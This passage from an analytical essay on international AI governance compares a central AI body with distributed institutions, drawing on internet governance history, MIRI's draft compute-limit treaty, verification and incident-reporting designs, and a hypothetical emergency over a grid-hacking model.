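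Central institutions can also be slow. Tariff negotiations among 19 countries took eight months in 1947, while the round that began in 1986, with 125 parties, took 91 months. The ITU's telephone treaty went 24 years without revision, and ITU members still can't agree on what to do with it. Voluntary, distributed systems can be just as slow, as IPv6 shows. But governments have set up some AI bodies quickly since 2020. The UN's scientific panel produced a report within a year of its creation, and 29 countries signed the WAICO agreement about a year after China proposed the organisation. It probably helped that neither body can give orders to developers.

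The 2020 paper also warns that a central body could be brittle, because lobbyists would have a single target and one failure could discredit the whole effort. ICANN's experience supports the first point, since California's attorney general needed to write to only one board to press for the rejection of the .org sale. But having many bodies doesn't prevent capture either, because a large company can afford to send people to every forum and a small charity can't.

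Strict rules tend to deter states from joining agreements. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement cut back its legal obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. The paper predicts that a central AI body would have to "restrict membership to have teeth, or lose its teeth to have wide participation". The internet's history fits this prediction. Every state could accept the Tunis Agenda because it left its main promise undefined, while 55 of the 144 eligible states did not sign the Dubai treaty. ICANN mostly avoided the problem by binding companies through contracts, which states did not have to ratify.

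Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, find a similar trade-off in AI. They scored 15 AI institutions and agreements on whom they admit and what they emphasise. Those that require shared values focus on rights and safety, while WAICO's plan admits any state and puts development and sovereignty first. They say this breadth leaves WAICO with thin common values. Most of them work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They scored WAICO on its stated aims, before any state had signed the agreement, so the result is a better guide to what China is offering than to how WAICO operates.

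States can also go "forum shopping", taking an issue to whichever body is likely to favour them. This sometimes helps, as when campaigners for a ban on landmines got their treaty by leaving a stalled forum for a new one. In internet governance it mostly achieved little. Governments took their complaints about the root from Tunis to Dubai and on to the General Assembly, and Huawei took New IP to the ITU, but networks had no reason to follow. But a state that moves to a laxer AI body loses no connections. Guey and colleagues see WAICO as a case of dissatisfied states creating a rival institution, so AI governance may already have this problem.

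Whether one body would coordinate policy better than many is the hardest of the six to settle. The WTO grew out of many separate trade deals, so scattered arrangements can become organised without a central plan, but that took decades. The internet's technical bodies kept their rules compatible because a mismatch would have broken connections. Cybercrime law had no such pressure and ended up with two rival treaties. Cihon and colleagues advised monitoring whether AI bodies contradict each other, work together or leave gaps before deciding whether to centralise. Guey and colleagues cite a later study, by Geith and others, that coded more than a hundred AI institutions and found only a weak division of labour among them. Attempts to connect them are still modest. DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026* (2026) reports a proposal from EuroDIG, a European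 internet governance forum, for non-voting liaisons between the IGF's advisory group and the UN's scientific panel on AI.

Maas, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, published a long book on the subject in 2025 but declined to offer a single blueprint. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026), a review of the book, objects that it pays too little attention to who has power. A few companies in a few countries decide what to build and when to release it, and they may have little reason to cooperate with either one body or many. This is also a fair criticism of the 2020 paper, which treats companies mainly as sources of expertise and lobbying.

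### The lessons of the World Summit

The Global Network Initiative (GNI), which brings companies and civil society groups together on human rights, argued for distributed AI governance in July 2026. *As the UN Launches its Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Pielemeier, Hickok and Kakkar, 2026) divides the record of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) into what it did well, what it wisely avoided and what it did badly.

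They credit the summit with involving an unprecedented range of groups and with tying digital policy to development, which gave poorer countries a reason to take part. The summit also treated access as a matter of cost, skills and content in local languages as well as cables. Two early AI summits, at Bletchley and in Seoul, were smaller and gave rich governments and technology companies too large a share of the seats.

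They think the summit was wise to create the IGF instead of bringing standard-setting under the UN or pursuing a global treaty on internet rules. They see the UN's decision to make the forum permanent as proof of that choice's value. They want the UN's AI Dialogue to build on the IGF and its national and regional offshoots, and to leave technical standards to the bodies that already write them.

Komaitis (2023) drew similar lessons earlier in *Why Internet Governance Must Inform AI Governance*, arguing that AI raises too many questions for states or companies to answer alone and that open processes leave room to correct mistakes. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues note that international coordination can mean long negotiations and fewer chances for countries to try different rules.

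GNI's article acknowledges that WSIS has produced few tangible results and has not closed the gaps in access that the summit identified. It therefore calls for the AI Dialogue to obtain ambitious commitments from governments and companies and to track whether they keep them.

The Dialogue probably cannot do this while avoiding everything the summit avoided. Governments and companies were comfortable at the IGF partly because it could not hold them to anything. The summit's restraint was also less deliberate than the article suggests, since several governments wanted an intergovernmental council but states couldn't agree on one. The lessons about participation and access apply well to AI. The lesson about avoiding treaties applies less well because it comes from a network whose users wanted to stay connected anyway, and developers racing each other mostly lack that kind of shared interest.

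### A council that could forbid training

The most detailed case for a central body with binding powers comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that believes superintelligence could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes the text of a draft agreement. An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as the first members.

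The agreement would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is strict enough to rule out the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, which took about four times as many operations. To enforce the limit, members would track down existing AI chips, follow the production of new ones and ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored site. The agreement would also restrict research into better algorithms, because otherwise developers could build a more dangerous model without exceeding the limit.

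Scher and colleagues argue that all this should be binding because voluntary restraint can't last. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, someone else might catch up in a couple of years, so the agreement has to cover everyone. They would keep the Council small so that it could change the rules quickly. They admit that the political will doesn't exist yet, that inspections might leak secrets and that the world would lose some benefits of AI.

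They argue from the size of the danger and the distrust between the two countries, and do not compare AI with the internet. Chesterman discusses that comparison in his 2025 review of Verity Harding's book *AI Needs You*, which uses the internet as one of three precedents for AI. He values the history, but says the people with the power to govern AI are not the ones with the most interest in doing it. His 2026 review adds that AI mostly changes activities that national laws already cover, whereas the early internet seemed to open up new territory. If that is right, governments have less reason to leave AI to a new private community than they had with domain names.

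Chesterman's own proposal is much milder than MIRI's. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) calls for an International AI Agency that would collect evidence, support common standards for testing and incident reporting, and help governments regulate. It wouldn't license every model, and a coalition could start it without waiting for the United States and China. Chesterman and Hall want companies and civil society involved, but say the agency must be "genuinely inclusive, not merely multistakeholder in name". Olivia Erdélyi and Judy Goldsmith proposed a middle course in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020), in which an intergovernmental organisation would begin as a place for debate and later acquire power to legislate, settle disputes and enforce rules. The Tunis promise of "enhanced cooperation" is a warning about that plan, because states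 that disagree about the later powers can keep a body at the debating stage for decades.

Many proposals for a central body are modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Brundage likes the idea and thinks chips would be easier to monitor than nuclear supplies, because one company, TSMC, dominates advanced manufacturing and another, ASML, makes the key machines. But he also points out that few people doubted the IAEA's main findings about Iran in 2025 and the country was bombed anyway, which shows that good inspections don't determine what governments do next.

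*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) doubts that any design would help with military and strategic AI. It argues that overlapping bodies can handle commercial AI, but that rival powers lack the shared norms, openness and means of verification that a common institution needs. Taken literally, this argument would rule out arms control between enemies, which the United States and the Soviet Union achieved several times. But the paper does identify the weak point in MIRI's plan, which is that the two rivals must agree before its Council can exist.

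### One narrow function at the centre

A mixed design would centralise one function and leave the rest to many bodies, as with the internet's root zone. Stauffacher (2026) sets out a three-layer version in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, published by the ICT4Peace Foundation. Binding international rules would cover only loss of control over the most advanced systems and their misuse for biological, cyber or military harm. Cooperation on testing methods and incident reports would be voluntary. States would decide everything else, including rules on content, data and how companies may use AI.

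His precedent is banking regulation after the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on shared standards for banks whose collapse would endanger the global system and left most other banking rules to each country. The comparison is useful, but the standards have no treaty behind them and bind a bank only because national supervisors adopt them. A narrow AI body could work the same way if enough countries wrote its rules into their own law.

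The choice of central function matters a great deal, because each candidate needs different help to bind anyone.

| Central function | What the body would do | What it would need in order to bind anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Collect reports of accidents and near misses, and warn others | National laws that require developers to report and penalise silence |
| Licensing of very large training runs | Approve or refuse runs above a threshold | National bans on unlicensed runs; chip makers and cloud companies that refuse to serve them |
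| Verification | Check that states and developers keep to agreed limits | A treaty that admits inspectors to data centres; members willing to punish violations |
| Certification of countries | Judge whether a country's own oversight is good enough | Members that restrict trade in chips or AI services with countries that fail |

Incident reporting would be the easiest to start. Guterres and the 21 countries both asked for more sharing of information about serious incidents, and a government can join without giving up control over its developers. But a developer benefits from other companies' reports and is embarrassed by its own, so a voluntary system would probably miss the worst cases.

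Licensing requires agreement on a threshold. Stauffacher suggests between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ operations, combined with proof of exceptional capability. That is 100 to 1,000 times MIRI's limit, so two bodies with the same job could cover very different numbers of developers. Any fixed threshold also goes out of date. If the computing needed for a given capability halved every year, a model that barely crossed the threshold today could be matched in three years with an eighth of the computing.

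Verification is the function rivals need most and the hardest one to build. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars to evade inspection. It calls for checks strong enough to make a secret training run take, for example, more than 100 times as long. Even then, inspectors would only report violations, and members would have to respond.

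*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes certifying jurisdictions. Of the four proposals, this is the closest to how browser makers treat certificate authorities, since both rely on exclusion from a market for enforcement. It would work only if the countries with the chips and the customers took part.

Each of these functions would need stronger incentives to keep its members than the root zone does. Stauffacher thinks poorer countries will accept binding rules only if they get access to AI in return, much as the nuclear non-proliferation treaty offered peaceful technology to states that gave up weapons. Many of these countries feel that promise was largely not kept, so he wants access to AI to come early and with funding. This could win over states that want AI, but it offers little to the United States or China, which already have it.

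A body with a narrow remit could also expand beyond it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) lists keeping to an appropriate scope among the main challenges for an AI rule-making agency. ICANN's bylaws bar it from regulating content, and an AI body would need a similar limit in its founding text. But it would also need a way to revise its technical thresholds, and a state that wanted to widen the body's remit could try to do so through those revisions.

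### An invented emergency

In a hypothetical case, a developer in country A plans to release a model in three weeks. On Monday its testers find that the model can break into the control software of electricity grids in 60 countries with little expert help. Country B, A's main rival, uses the same software and has its own frontier developer.

With many bodies and no central one, the developer would probably call the software's maker, its own government and a few competitors it trusts, all within hours. The developer can postpone the release, the software maker can write a patch within weeks, and each grid operator can install it. Some operators would still be running the old version a year later, as many computer owners were after Conficker. Country A's government can restrict the model if its law allows, but it might also keep the flaw secret for its own use. Country B may not learn of the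 flaw until the patch appears. There is no international decision for it to block, and its own developer can release a similar model at any time.

Under MIRI's agreement, the training run would almost certainly have been illegal, and inspectors should have stopped it before the model existed. A central council might instead allow such runs but have the power to halt dangerous models. The developer would have to report at once, so the council's members, including B, would learn of the problem on Monday night. If the members have given the council emergency powers, it can order A's developer to lock the model away by Wednesday and forbid B's developer to build one like it. If every major member has to agree, B can hold up the order until A relaxes its chip controls. If a majority is enough, B can be outvoted but still keep inspectors out of its data centres, which leaves the others with sanctions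 or force. Country A also has a reason to delay its report, because a full account would show B's officials how to switch off A's power.

Suppose the central body in the mixed design handles only incident reports. Laws in the member states require the developer to tell its national testing institute within 24 hours and forbid release for 30 days. On Tuesday the institute sends the central body a warning that names the software and the severity but leaves out the method. The central body alerts the software's maker immediately and all member states ten days later, or sooner if a patch is ready. National regulators enforce the ban on release, other institutes test similar models, and grid operators install the patch.

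Country B can't veto the warning, because nobody votes on it. But B can let its developer ignore the 30-day rule, and the central body can't punish B for it. B may also resent having an unprotected grid for ten days while A's government already knows about the flaw. If B leaves in protest, it stops getting warnings about the software that runs its grid, so it has some reason to stay. It could also remain a member and read everyone else's warnings without ever sending one.
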